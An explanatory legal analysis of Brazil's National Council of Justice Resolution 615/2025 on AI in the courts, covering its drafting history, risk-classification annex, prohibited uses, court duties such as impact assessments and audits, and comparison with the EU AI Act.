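# Brazil's National Council of Justice Resolution 615/2025: risk classification of AI in the courts

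## What the resolution is and how it differs from the 2020 rules

Resolution 615 governs the use of artificial intelligence in Brazil's courts. The president of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (National Council of Justice, CNJ), the constitutional body that oversees the administration of the judiciary, signed it on 11 March 2025. *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bans a few uses of AI, classifies the others as high or low risk in an annex, and sets duties for each level. It replaced Resolution 332 of August 2020, a much shorter document that was written before the arrival of chatbots and had no risk levels.

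AI appeals to Brazilian judges largely because of their workload. Edson Fachin, who presides over both the Supreme Federal Court and the CNJ, cited 75 million cases when he defended the technology in June 2026, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). In *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, Galf (2026) interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved from a domestic violence court to a civil one only because he was willing to try AI on a caseload he found absurdly large and repetitive. He insists that he and his staff check everything. In its annex, the CNJ lists routine jobs that include sorting and grouping case files, transcribing hearings, summarising documents, finding precedents and drafting passages that a judge then finishes.

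Courts register these tools on Sinapses, the CNJ's national platform, where they can also store, test, train, distribute and audit AI models. Sinapses sits on the judiciary's shared digital platform, PDPJ-Br, so one court can use another's model. The CNJ can also use the register to see which tools the courts are running.

### The CNJ's power and its limit

Congress created the CNJ in 2004 by adding article 103-B to the Constitution. The council does not decide lawsuits, but the article's fourth paragraph charges it with making the courts respect the principles of public administration and lets it issue regulatory acts within its competence. A CNJ resolution is one such act, and it binds the state, federal, labour, electoral and military courts and the superior courts above them.

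The Supreme Federal Court is exempt from the authority of the National Council of Justice (CNJ). The preamble to the CNJ's earlier rules, *Resolução No 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020), cites this exemption together with article 103-B of the Constitution, but the article doesn't contain it. The exemption comes from a 2005 ruling in which the court upheld the council's creation but held that the council has no authority over it (ADI 3367). Because the court hears challenges to the council's acts, the council cannot also supervise the court.

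### The rules of 2020

Resolution 332 had 31 articles, most of them principles. Courts had to keep AI compatible with fundamental rights, use representative data and check every model for discriminatory tendencies before putting it into production. If a court could not remove a bias, it had to stop using the model and record why. Judges and staff had to be able to review any proposed decision and the data behind it, and the proposal could never bind them. When courts chose a technique for systems that helped prepare judicial decisions, article 19 required them to give the most weight to whether the system could explain the steps that led to its result.

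The 2020 rules required a court to notify the CNJ as soon as it began research on a model, state the aims, and deposit the model in Sinapses. The court could not duplicate a model that another court already had or was working on. People responsible for breaches faced investigation and, where warranted, punishment.

The 2020 rules said only that the use of AI in criminal matters should not be encouraged, especially models that suggest predictive decisions. The same article allowed several uses, including tools that calculate sentences and limitation periods, check for repeat offending, and sort files. Its one firm rule was that tools checking for repeat offending must not point to a conclusion worse for the defendant than the one the judge would have reached without them. It is unclear how anyone would verify this. Facial recognition for any purpose needed the CNJ's authorisation before implementation.

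The 2020 rules assume that a court builds or commissions a model for a known purpose and can hand it over to Sinapses. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio, video or code, fits these rules badly. A judge can open a chatbot account in minutes, with no court project to register. The supplier keeps the model, so the court has nothing to deposit, and the contents of a case file may end up on a company's servers. A large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots, also does not produce a dependable account of the steps behind its answer, which was the main test under article 19. The CNJ wrote in the 2025 preamble that Resolution 332 had focused on the case-management tools of its day, and that generative AI brought risks to national sovereignty, information security and privacy, and could intensify bias.

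### From complaint to gazette

The CNJ had already received a complaint questioning the use of ChatGPT to write judicial acts (*Procedimento de Controle Administrativo* no. 0000416-89.2023). It dismissed the case on the grounds that the petitioner had shown no specific administrative act to review, that Resolution 332 of 2020 already dealt with AI, and that a working group was in place. In the preamble to the 2025 resolution, the council cites its technology commission's opinion from the case and states that Resolution 332 needs updating.

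The CNJ set up a working group by Ordinance 338 to study generative AI and propose rules for it. The English translation of the resolution, *Resolution No. 615/2025, of March 11, 2025* (CNJ, 2025), dates the ordinance to 30 November 2023. A draft that the CNJ (2024) circulated in September 2024 only amended Resolution 332. From 25 to 27 September, the council held a public hearing, where it collected suggestions from judges, other legal professionals, civil society, experts, and public and private institutions. The text that the group approved at its ninth meeting, on 12 December 2024, was a free-standing resolution rather than an amendment, as the draft from the CNJ (2025) shows.

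The council's plenary adopted the rules unanimously on 18 February 2025, with councillor Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello as rapporteur. Suggestions kept arriving until the last moments, according to *CNJ aprova resolução regulamentando o uso da IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), a CNJ notice reprinted by the regional labour court TRT-9. The council's president signed the rules on 11 March, and the CNJ published them in its electronic gazette on 14 March.

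Article 47 delayed the resolution's entry into force until 120 days after publication, and article 45 gave courts 12 months from publication to bring systems already in use or in development into compliance. Counting from 14 March 2025, the resolution took effect on 12 July 2025 and the adaptation period ended on 14 March 2026. However, Brazil's statute on electronic court gazettes treats the working day after release as the day of publication. That would be Monday 17 March, which moves the dates to 15 July 2025 and 17 March 2026. On either count, courts had about eight months in which the new rules applied but older systems could still fall short of them. Resolution 332 stayed in force until the new text replaced it in July 2025.

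The CNJ has since amended the resolution through Resolution 674/2026 (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*).

### What changed

| Matter | Resolution 332 (2020) | Resolution 615 (2025, as signed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk levels | None | High and low, by purpose, in a risk annex |
| Bans | No list of prohibited uses; AI in criminal matters not to be encouraged | Four groups of prohibited uses in article 10 |
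| Impact assessment | None; a bias check on each model before production | Continuing algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | A chapter of its own, covering private subscriptions and court contracts |
| Supervising body | The CNJ itself | A National Committee on AI in the Judiciary, under the CNJ plenary |
| Audit | A general principle, with no set procedure | Regular audits for high-risk systems, under a protocol from the Committee |
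| Incident reporting | All adverse events, no deadline | Defined adverse events, within 72 hours of identification |

Resolution 615/2025 keeps much of the 2020 text, some of it almost word for word. It retains both Sinapses and the public list of court AI systems. Courts must still give up a model if they cannot remove its bias, and no AI output binds a judge. They must also still publish who is responsible for a system, what it cost, which partners took part and whether it achieved the intended results.

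The main change is that duties now depend on a system's risk level. Under the 2020 rules, much the same duties applied to a transcription tool as to a tool for weighing evidence. Now the court first evaluates the system's risk level itself, in a preliminary assessment, and the heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided the courts classify systems correctly.

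The chapter on generative AI is also new. Judges and staff may use commercial language models as an aid, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no tool made for judicial work, they may subscribe privately. The conditions include training, a ban on high-risk uses, and a ban on using confidential material unless it is anonymised or otherwise effectively protected. The judge remains fully responsible for the decision.

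Resolution 615 also gives outside bodies oversight rights that had no equivalent in Resolution 332. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar association (Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil, OAB), the public prosecutors and other entitled bodies can see the algorithmic impact assessment and petition the Committee to consider an audit.

However, Resolution 615 weakened some of the 2020 safeguards. In criminal matters, it replaces the general discouragement of AI with a ban on tools that judge personal traits to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. This clearly strengthens protection against predictive tools. But the 2020 rule protected defendants in a separate task, checking whether past convictions make someone a repeat offender in law, and Resolution 615 has no equivalent protection.

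The 2020 rules required authorisation for every facial recognition system. Article 37 of the new resolution requires it only for high-risk systems, meaning those that monitor people's behaviour, and the annex excludes simple identity checks and duly justified public security work. The requirement is stricter where it still applies, because the court must get authorisation before developing a system, not just before implementing it, and must present a plan to address bias by race, social condition and place of residence.

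The 2025 resolution also weakens the requirement for explanation. Article 19 of the 2020 text included a preference for techniques that show their steps, and the new text has no equivalent. Most of the new duties to make results explainable apply only "whenever technically possible". The CNJ could hardly have allowed language models without some such concession, but the concession covers the systems whose reasoning is hardest to check.

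Article 26 of Resolution 332 provided for punishing those responsible. Resolution 615 does not repeat that explicit threat. Its Article 40 provides for monitoring "without disciplinary character", after which the Committee may report problems to whichever body has the power to act, so discipline remains possible.

Registration rules are somewhat looser. Courts now report their research when it ends instead of when it starts. They don't have to deposit source code and data where licences restrict public sharing, as long as they name the components, versions and suppliers. The CNJ discourages duplicate projects, which it used to forbid. The new deadline for incidents comes with a definition that covers harm to a system's operation, to data security or to services. The 2020 duty covered all adverse events but did not define the term. Under the new definition, a skewed draft that a judge adopts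 without noticing the skew may or may not count as harm to a service.

Article 18 of Resolution 332 required courts to tell outside users when an intelligent system played a part in the services they received, with no exception for judgments. Resolution 615 repeats the general duty to disclose but lets the judge choose whether to mention AI in the text of a decision. It also adds a requirement that the court's internal system log the use automatically, which helps auditors but does little for litigants. Queiroz, writing about a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges, points out that a court can issue a judgment drafted with AI without the citizen ever hearing of it. According to CNJ data that Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, reported on 2 December, only 5.5% of judges systematically say when they use AI.

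### Rules without a statute

Brazil has no general law on AI, and in 2020 the CNJ gave the lack of specific Brazilian rules as one of its reasons for acting. This is open to the objection that an administrative body cannot fill such a gap on its own. Under article 5 of the Constitution, only a law can oblige people to do something or refrain from it, and article 22 reserves procedural law to the federal legislature. Whether a party learns that software helped write the judgment against her looks much like a matter of procedure, as does the question of which tools a judge may use to weigh evidence. *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário* (Brochado and Soares, 2026) discusses a related concern, the limits of judicial self-regulation, in connection with impact assessment.

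The usual reply to the objection that Resolution 615 has no statute behind it relies on a Supreme Federal Court case about nepotism. In 2005 the CNJ banned judges from hiring relatives, also without a statute, and the court upheld the ban (ADC 12). It reasoned that, on subjects article 103-B assigns to the council, the council's resolutions draw their force directly from the Constitution and don't require an act of Congress. That reasoning covers most of Resolution 615, since nearly every duty in it falls on courts and concerns their own software, contracts and staff.

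The precedent about hiring relatives covers the resolution's outlying provisions less well. Article 16, for instance, requires technology companies that serve the courts, or whose platforms directly affect the work of Brazilian courts, to obey Brazilian law and court decisions. Whether the precedent covers this matters little, because the companies must obey anyway, and the part with practical effect is an instruction to courts to write the requirement into their contracts. The disclosure rule is a harder case because it governs what a judge owes the parties, which the precedent does not settle.

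A pending bill, PL 2338/2023, would settle much of this. It would regulate AI across the country and, like the resolution, sort systems by risk. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024), two days before the CNJ's working group approved its own draft. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). The next month, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, created a special committee for it (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025).

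The bill has stayed in the Chamber. In June 2026, Hugo Motta postponed the vote while the text was still being prepared and a deal with the Senate was outstanding (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 1 October, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). No report of a vote had appeared by early December.

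Passing the bill would not automatically invalidate the resolution. Under article 44, the CNJ's rules apply alongside other Brazilian law, and the Committee must bring the risk categories into line with legislation when it periodically reviews them.

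## How uses are sorted into prohibited, high risk and low risk

In the preliminary assessment, the court that develops or buys an AI system considers the factors in article 9 of Resolution 615: the potential effect on fundamental rights, the complexity of the model, its financial sustainability, its intended and potential uses, and the amount of sensitive data involved. Financial sustainability is an odd factor to include, since a tool that a court can't afford to maintain is mainly a budget problem. The CNJ attached no weights to these factors, and article 11 assigns the risk level by purpose, through the risk annex, so a system's purpose matters far more than how it works.

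The court should preferably assess the system's risk while testing it. For a low-risk application it may wait until internal use begins, but this is slightly circular, because the court must already believe the system is low risk to use the later date. The timing is also awkward for high-risk systems, because Article 24 requires courts to register them before development starts, when there is nothing to test. A careful court will classify the project on paper first and check the result in testing.

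The Committee must set the guidelines and criteria for this classification after hearing courts, developers and civil society. Its internal rules, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026), list this task first among its powers. Without such criteria, a court can rely only on the wording of the resolution.

The CNJ wrote no questionnaire, but the structure of articles 10 and 11 implies an order:

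1. Does article 10 ban the purpose? If so, the court may neither develop nor use the system.
2. If not, does the purpose match one of the entries AR1 to AR5, with no exception applying? Then the system is high risk.
3. If not, does the purpose match one of the entries BR1 to BR8 and meet the conditions attached to it? Then the system is low risk.

The three questions leave some systems unclassified. A summariser that nobody supervises fails the condition in BR1, but no high-risk entry covers it, and the resolution has no default level. It also has no rule for a tool whose functions fall at different levels. Caballero, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, faced this problem when they applied the September 2024 draft to the 140 AI projects then listed on Sinapses. They rated 91 as purely low risk, 26 as purely high risk and 2 as banned. Eight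 had descriptions with too little detail to classify, which leaves 13 with mixed functions. The researchers thought the higher level should govern those 13. That seems right, because otherwise a court could lower a tool's rating by adding harmless features to it.

### The four bans

Article 10 prohibits both the development and the use of:

- systems whose proposed results people cannot review during training, development and use, or that leave the user wholly dependent on a result with no way to change it;
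- systems that judge people's personality traits, characteristics or behaviour to assess or predict crime or reoffending in the reasoning of judicial decisions, or that build personal profiles, for prediction or statistics, to justify decisions in labour cases;
- systems that classify or rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to assess how plausible their rights, claims or testimony are;
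- systems that identify or authenticate biometric patterns to recognise emotions.

The ban on emotion recognition is the simplest to apply because, unlike the ban on predicting crime, it doesn't depend on what the court does with the result. The state court of Ceará had registered a project to predict whether a woman who had suffered domestic violence would suffer it again, using answers to a national risk questionnaire and past case records. Caballero and colleagues classed the project as banned under a draft that prohibited such predictions however the court used them. The final text bans them only when they are used in the reasoning of judicial decisions. If a judge cites the score when ruling on a protective order, the ban applies, even though the tool is meant to protect the victim. If the court uses the score to choose which women a support team calls first, the ban probably doesn't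 apply, and the tool is assessed as profiling under AR1.

The other project they classified as banned was a system at the electoral court of Pernambuco that scans X and Reddit for false claims about elections and sends out corrections. That classification fits poorly, even under the draft, because the system examines posts and does not predict anyone's crimes.

A system can also become prohibited after a court has approved it, for instance if judges start quoting in their decisions a score that the court built for planning. Courts must monitor continuously for this and discontinue any system that becomes prohibited. The court must also record in Sinapses its reasons and the steps it took, so that the Committee can study the case to prevent others. Article 10 does not provide for correcting the system instead, whereas Article 8 lets a court suspend or correct a biased system before discontinuing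 it.

### The two lists

The high-risk entries mostly concern judging people, evidence and law. The low-risk entries concern office work, research and writing, and most include a condition about human control.

| Code | Purpose | Exception or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AR1 | Identifying profiles and behavioural patterns of people or groups | Not high risk if the situation is one of "minimum or controlled" risk under established objective criteria |
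| AR2 | Assessing whether evidence is adequate and weighing it in contested proceedings | None; applies especially where the assessment may directly influence the decision |
| AR3 | Investigating, weighing, classifying or interpreting facts as crimes, lesser offences or offences by minors | Excludes mere routine in carrying out sentences and measures for young offenders |
| AR4 | Reaching conclusive judgments on how a rule or precedent applies to specific facts, including the type and amount of damage | None |
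| AR5 | Facial or biometric identification to monitor behaviour | Excludes simple identity checks and duly justified public security work |
| BR1 | Routine procedural steps and administrative support: sorting and grouping files, completing records, certifying, transcribing, summarising | A responsible person supervises |
| BR2 | Detecting patterns in decisions, departures from them, and relevant precedents | Internal support and consistency of case law; no replacement of human evaluation |
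| BR3 | Management reports and statistical analysis of case law to inform judges | No replacement of human evaluation; no moral assessment of evidence or of people's profiles and conduct |
| BR4 | Supporting text for judicial acts | The judge supervises, gives the instructions and settles the final version |
| BR5 | Improving or formatting work a person has already done, or a task preparatory to a high-risk one | Improvements must not materially change the result |
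| BR6 | Statistics for judicial policy | Continuous human supervision, especially against biased conclusions |
| BR7 | Transcribing audio and video to help the judge | A responsible person makes the final review |
| BR8 | Anonymising documents or their display | None |

Both lists open with the same wording, which covers systems that perform a task and systems that only help a person perform it. A judge who uses a tool to weigh evidence is therefore using a high-risk system, even if the judge double-checks everything it produces.

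### Six tools classified

A **petition summariser** is low risk because BR1 lists summarising documents, but its output must remain a summary. If the output also states that the claim is out of time, the tool has applied law to facts.

A **precedent finder** is low risk under BR2, as long as it serves the court internally and a person still evaluates the case. A tool that does slightly more can be rated higher. Intelligentia, used at the federal regional court TRF2, compares a new case with cases already classified and proposes the same "theme", among other things. A theme is a numbered legal question that a higher court settles once for all similar cases. Caballero and colleagues rated Intelligentia high risk because they saw its output as a conclusive judgment on how precedent applies. They used a draft of BR2 that did not mention finding relevant precedents. The final version does, so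 a court could now defend a low rating, although proposing which theme governs a case is still close to reaching a conclusion about that case.

A tool that follows a judge's instructions to draft a ruling is low risk under BR4. For example, the judge may decide to reject the limitation defence and grant the claim, give the reasons, and have the system write the text.

A tool that reads the facts and proposes compensation is high risk, even if the figure is called a suggestion. AR4 expressly includes quantifying damage, in criminal and other cases.

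A tool that weighs evidence, for example by rating an expert report above a witness statement, is high risk under AR2. If it rates the witness lower because of personality or social position, article 10 prohibits the tool.

The resolution bans using a reoffending score to justify a decision, such as keeping a defendant in custody before trial, so the court does not need to consult the annex.

### Where the lines blur

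The annex is hardest to apply to drafting. The high-risk category AR4 covers conclusive judgments that apply law to facts, but the low-risk category BR4 covers draft text that may deal with preliminary questions and the merits of the case, and such text is full of those judgments. Under the most workable reading, the category depends on who supplied the conclusion. If the judge did, the system is only writing it up, and BR4 applies. If the judge uploads the case file and asks for a ruling, the system has chosen the outcome, so AR4 applies even if the judge later edits the draft.

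However, this test applies to individual requests, while courts classify whole systems. The same chatbot can do BR4 work in one request and AR4 work in the next. Article 9 requires courts to consider potential uses as well as intended ones, which would make any general drafting tool high risk and leave very little in BR4. A court that looks only at intended use will classify the same software as low risk.

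Caballero and colleagues wanted to avoid the problem by moving the drafting entry to the high-risk list, and in their own exercise they treated every tool that influences draft rulings as high risk. The CNJ kept the entry where it was but changed its wording. The September draft required the judge to supervise, settle the final version and decide preliminary questions and the merits. The final text instead requires the work to follow the judge's instructions, "especially" on those decisions. The reference to instructions is useful, but the earlier wording made it clearer that the judge decides.

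BR5 creates a second gap by classifying tasks preparatory to a high-risk task as low risk, since almost anything short of a final answer can pass for preparation. Extracting every passage in which a witness mentions a date is plainly preparatory. Ranking those passages by how well they support the claimant's version looks much more like weighing evidence, yet a supplier could sell it as a preparatory module. At the extreme, a court could divide an evidence-weighing system into several low-risk parts and one small high-risk part. A sensible court would classify the whole chain by what it produces, but the annex does not require this.

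AR1 has a more basic defect. It exempts profiling in situations of "minimum or controlled" risk, under "established" objective criteria, but the resolution doesn't define that level of risk or specify who establishes the criteria. The Committee is the obvious candidate. For example, a tool that flags lawyers who file unusually large numbers of near-identical suits falls under AR1 because it identifies a behavioural pattern. A court might call the risk controlled because a clerk checks each flag, and the lawyers might well disagree, but the text provides little support for either position.

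### Choosing what the judge reads

Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), contend that the CNJ's rules still leave decisive stages of judging uncontrolled. The low-risk list gives some support to this objection. A system that groups cases, summarises the petition and picks the precedents shapes what the judge has in mind when deciding, even though it decides nothing itself. If a summary leaves out the defendant's second argument, the judge may never consider it.

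The resolution provides for human review of the work. BR1 requires supervision, and BR2 does not allow AI to replace human evaluation. Article 32 keeps the right, established in 2020, to review an output and the data behind it. Article 34 adds that the judge must be able to change any output, where applicable.

This reply works well for errors visible on the page, such as a wrong date or an invented precedent, but it is much weaker for omissions. A judge can find a missing argument only by reading the file, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary. In Brazil, a party can file *embargos de declaração*, a motion asking the judge to address a point that the decision left out. This offers some help, but it leaves the party to catch the omission, and the party may not know that a machine prepared the summary. Moving every summariser to the high-risk list would be a heavy response for tools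 that courts use on routine files. Regularly comparing a sample of summaries with the full files would address the problem more directly.

### The level decides which tools are allowed

A high-risk rating also limits which generative AI tools can be used. Article 19 bans the use of private subscriptions for high-risk purposes, and article 20 contains a corresponding ban for private or external systems that a court contracts.

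A judge with a private chatbot subscription, where the rules permit one, may therefore use it to summarise a public petition or tidy the prose of a ruling, but may not ask it how much the claimant should receive or which witness is more believable. Crossing the line from BR4 to AR4 requires more safeguards in a court's own system but is forbidden with an external chatbot. A judge using an external chatbot might cross it by typing a single vague request.

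It is less clear which models count as external. Many institutions build their own interface to a commercial model that the supplier controls and hosts, and the resolution does not define "private" or "external" for this case. The bar in article 20 appears among the rules for models that courts contract, which suggests that a contract alone does not make a model internal. On that reading, a court that wants generative AI for high-risk work needs a model under the judiciary's own control. A looser reading would allow a commercial model inside a court-run tool, and the bar would then mainly affect personal accounts and off-the-shelf products.

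### How the lists changed in drafting

The September 2024 draft from the CNJ was stricter on this point. Its article on contracts barred generative AI from high-risk uses without distinguishing internal systems from external ones. The version that the CNJ (2024) working group approved in December introduced the distinction, and it also rewrote much of the annex:

- **AR1** had covered all profiling that was not already banned. December added the exemption for minimum or controlled risk.
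- **AR2** had covered the credibility and weight of evidence in any action. December dropped the word credibility and limited the entry to contested proceedings, which leaves out matters such as divorce by consent.
- **AR3** had covered the interpretation of facts for applying any legal rule, in criminal cases or not. December confined it to facts treated as offences.
- **AR5** had exempted only identity checks. December added the exemption for public security.
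- **BR2** gained the detection of precedents, which makes the low rating for search tools explicit.

The change to AR3 probably matters most in civil courts. A tool that reconstructs from the case file who broke a contract, and when, would have been high risk in September. Now it is high risk only if it weighs evidence or reaches a legal conclusion, and a court may be able to present it as preparation under BR5. In return, the drafters tightened the low-risk list in December by adding human supervision to BR1 and BR6 and a final human review to BR7.

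The December version limited the ban on crime prediction to the reasoning of judicial decisions, but widened the ban on ranking people to include their social situation and their testimony. The CNJ's February 2025 version added the clause on labour cases. It still banned systems that did not allow human review of the data they used, but the published resolution omits the reference to data. The omission matters because suppliers of commercial language models rarely let outsiders inspect their training data, and a strict reading of the earlier text could have excluded most of them. The CNJ's English translation is unreliable on these points because it keeps the reference to data and lacks the labour clause.

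The annex did not change between December and signature. The CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amends only article 15, on the Committee, so it leaves the sorting rules unchanged.

### The European entry for courts

The European Union's AI Act also has a high-risk entry for courts, in point 8 of Annex III. It covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to specific facts, as well as similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. This entry is broader than the Brazilian list because it includes legal research, whereas a tool for finding precedents is low risk under BR2.

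The exceptions narrow the gap. Article 6 of the Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. BR2 and BR5 closely resemble parts of that list. But the European exception never covers a system that profiles people, while Brazil's AR1 includes an exemption for profiling.

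Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for these high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date for European courts and their suppliers depends on the outcome of that proposal.

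## What a court must do once a system is classified

Suppose a state court wants two AI tools. One reads the file in a consumer case and proposes how much the company should pay, and is high risk under AR4. The other summarises petitions and is low risk under BR1. The table sets out what the court must do for each.

| Stage | Compensation tool | Petition summariser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration in Sinapses | After preliminary studies, before development starts | Before production |
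| Content of the entry | Aims and expected results, with compulsory updates at each new phase or relevant version | Purpose, aims, whether the court built or bought it, and whether it worked alone |
| Before production | Seven measures in article 13, plus the general duties in article 12 | General duties in article 12 |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory and continuing | Only if the Committee orders one |
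| In daily use | Regular audits and continuous monitoring | Periodic monitoring and review, to check that the tool is still low risk |

Even for a low-risk system, the general duties in article 12 are substantial. For either tool, the court must publish reports on how it works, what data it uses and who supervises it. The court must also watch for bias and correct it, and put named people or an internal committee in charge of compliance. The bar, public prosecutors, public defenders and government lawyers can have access, as the case requires, to the audit and monitoring reports and to the tool's settings.

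### Registering a tool before it exists

Registering high-risk systems early makes sense because the CNJ and other courts learn of a project while its design can still change. But a court that waits until testing to classify a tool, the preferred time under article 9, may discover that it should have registered the tool months earlier. The resolution has no procedure for late registration.

The timing is simple for the compensation tool, since its purpose puts it under AR4 from the first day. It is harder for tools that gain functions later. A court might build a drafting tool that writes up the judge's own conclusions, rate it low risk under BR4, and a year later add a button that suggests a compensation amount. Article 24 doesn't explicitly address this, but the prudent course is to treat the button as a new high-risk project and register it before anyone writes the code.

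Commercial products fit even less well, because the supplier has usually finished development before the court signs a contract. The most sensible reading is that the court must register the product before starting to adapt it, but the text doesn't specify this either.

### Seven measures before production

Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems. Before the compensation tool goes into production, the court must:

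1. use training, validation and test data that are suitable, representative and balanced for the people and places concerned, whenever technically possible;
2. record the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind the results, for later audit;
3. state in plain language what the tool is for and what results the court expects;
4. document in plain language how the tool works and the choices behind its design, and keep the document current;
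5. log the tool's operation automatically, whenever technically possible, to check accuracy and detect discrimination or misuse;
6. take steps against bias, and adopt policies on social responsibility and sustainability;
7. make the results explainable, whenever technically possible, and give people enough information to interpret them, within the limits of copyright and trade secrecy.

For a compensation tool, the first and sixth measures can conflict. If judges have tended to award poorer claimants less for the same injury, a tool trained on a faithful sample of past judgments will learn to do the same. Article 7 describes representative data as data that avoid this kind of bias, but the court still has to find the bias and decide what a fair award would have been.

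Three of the seven measures apply only "whenever technically possible", a qualifier the CNJ also wrote into its definitions of auditability and explainability. The qualifier is hardest to defend for logs, since almost any software can keep them. Article 13 doesn't say who decides what is possible, and a court that skips a measure has no express duty to record why. Monteiro and Lins, in *Algorithmic Governance in the Judiciary*, criticise the resolution more broadly for lacking robust and binding technical structures. If courts briefly stated in Sinapses which measures they left out and why, auditors could at least test those reasons.

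### The impact assessment

In the algorithmic impact assessment, the court must examine how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights and identify ways to prevent or reduce harm and increase the system's benefits. Article 14 makes the assessment a continuing process that includes audits, monitoring, periodic reviews and corrections. The court must follow technical requirements that the Committee draws up beforehand.

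A useful assessment of the compensation tool would compare the amounts it proposes for similar injuries to claimants of different sex, race and neighbourhood, and measure how often judges change those amounts. If judges accept them in nearly every case, the tool is in practice setting the awards, even if the court's rules require human control. The resolution doesn't list these checks, so the quality of the assessments will depend heavily on the Committee's requirements.

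The public should take part while the court prepares the assessment, even if only in a simplified way. Representatives of the bar association (OAB), the public prosecutors and the public defenders should follow the work and have access to the reports. Article 14 requires all of this only "whenever possible", which makes it easy for a court to skip. An excluded OAB can still demand the assessment under article 5 once there are signs that the tool violates fundamental rights, but it may struggle to find such signs without having seen the assessment.

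The court must post reports to Sinapses that give its conclusions and any corrective action in terms the general public can understand. It must also post a public summary there, which may leave out sensitive or confidential data and material protected by intellectual property rights. The CNJ doesn't require the court to publish the whole assessment.

Article 14 also sets no deadline for the assessment. Article 13 doesn't list it among the measures required before production, so a court could argue that the assessment, as a continuing process, may begin after judges have started using the tool. This is a poor reading, because an assessment meant to identify preventive measures is of little use after the harm has occurred. But the CNJ could have ruled it out by adding the assessment to article 13's list.

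### Audit and monitoring

Monitoring and auditing are different tasks, though the resolution often mentions them together. Article 41 defines monitoring as a simplified set of checks and good practices covering data, processes and products. The court uses them to verify that a system runs properly and still complies with the rules. For an audit, the Committee must set a method that takes account of the system's risks, safeguards and documentation.

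For the compensation tool, monitoring might mean counting each month how often judges change the proposed amount. An auditor might take a few hundred decided cases, change only the claimant's address and run them again. This test is far more likely to expose discrimination, but it costs more, so it is reasonable to reserve regular audits for high-risk systems.

Article 1 makes the depth of auditing and monitoring proportional to a system's impact. Courts need not provide unrestricted access to source code, provided they have other means of transparency and control over the use of data and automated decisions. This limits auditors less than it might seem, because a language model's behaviour comes mostly from the numerical values it acquired in training. An auditor would learn little from the code that runs the model about why it proposes 5,000 reais instead of 10,000, and would learn more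 by testing it on real cases. For those tests, the auditor would need the same version of the model that the judges used, which a supplier that hosts the model may have replaced.

Article 27 requires courts to keep a copy of each dataset used for a relevant version, but they may delete it one year after it goes out of use if its volume makes long storage unworkable. Training data may therefore also be deleted before an appeal ends, since an appeal can easily last more than a year.

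Article 39 requires a court to publish an account of each system, including its performance and its risk of error. The court or the Committee may then submit that account to external audit, but nothing requires the court to do so. If the Committee finds a breach, it sets a deadline for correction based on how serious the breach is.

### When a tool goes wrong

If the court finds that its compensation tool discriminates, article 8 lets it suspend the tool, immediately or on a schedule, and try to correct it. If the court can't remove the bias, it must withdraw the tool, cancel the project's registration in Sinapses and report what it did and why. The court may send that report for independent analysis.

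Article 8 doesn't require the court to review judgments that the tool has already influenced, or to tell the claimants who may have received too little. Those claimants would have to appeal within the ordinary time limits, probably without knowing that a tool had proposed the amount.

The duty to report adverse events also covers low-risk systems. Within 72 hours of identifying an adverse event, the court must send the Committee a description of the incident, its causes and the corrective measures. Three days is a short time to establish a cause, so many first reports will presumably be provisional.

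The rule works best for sudden incidents. If a clerk uploads a sealed family case to an outside chatbot, the upload has plainly compromised data security, and the deadline runs from when the court finds out. According to Queiroz, the manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges tells users to stop uploading, record what happened and immediately alert the responsible department. It also warns that deleting the conversation does not guarantee that the data is deleted.

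If a compensation tool gradually drifts towards lower awards, there may be no single incident to identify. The court will find the problem only if its monitoring is good enough, so a court that monitors badly will have less to report.

### What the courts have registered

The best figures on compliance come from two questionnaires that the CNJ sent to courts in late 2025, one about each court and one about each project. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) contains the answers on projects and covers 157 projects in 43 courts. All the answers are self-reported, and the courts still had until March 2026 to make older systems comply.

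| Risk level given by the court | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| Low | 108 |
| High | 6 |
| "Medium" | 1 |
| Not yet assessed | 40 |
| Level unknown to the respondent | 2 |

The resolution has no medium level, so at least one respondent had not understood the basic scheme. The courts rated only six projects high risk, although they said that 56 generate text such as drafts, orders and judgments, and the CNJ placed 52 in the group that directly supports judging. Caballero and colleagues had rated 26 of their 140 projects as purely high risk, partly because they counted every tool that influences draft rulings. Some of the remaining difference is probably because courts rate their own projects, and a high rating brings them much more work.

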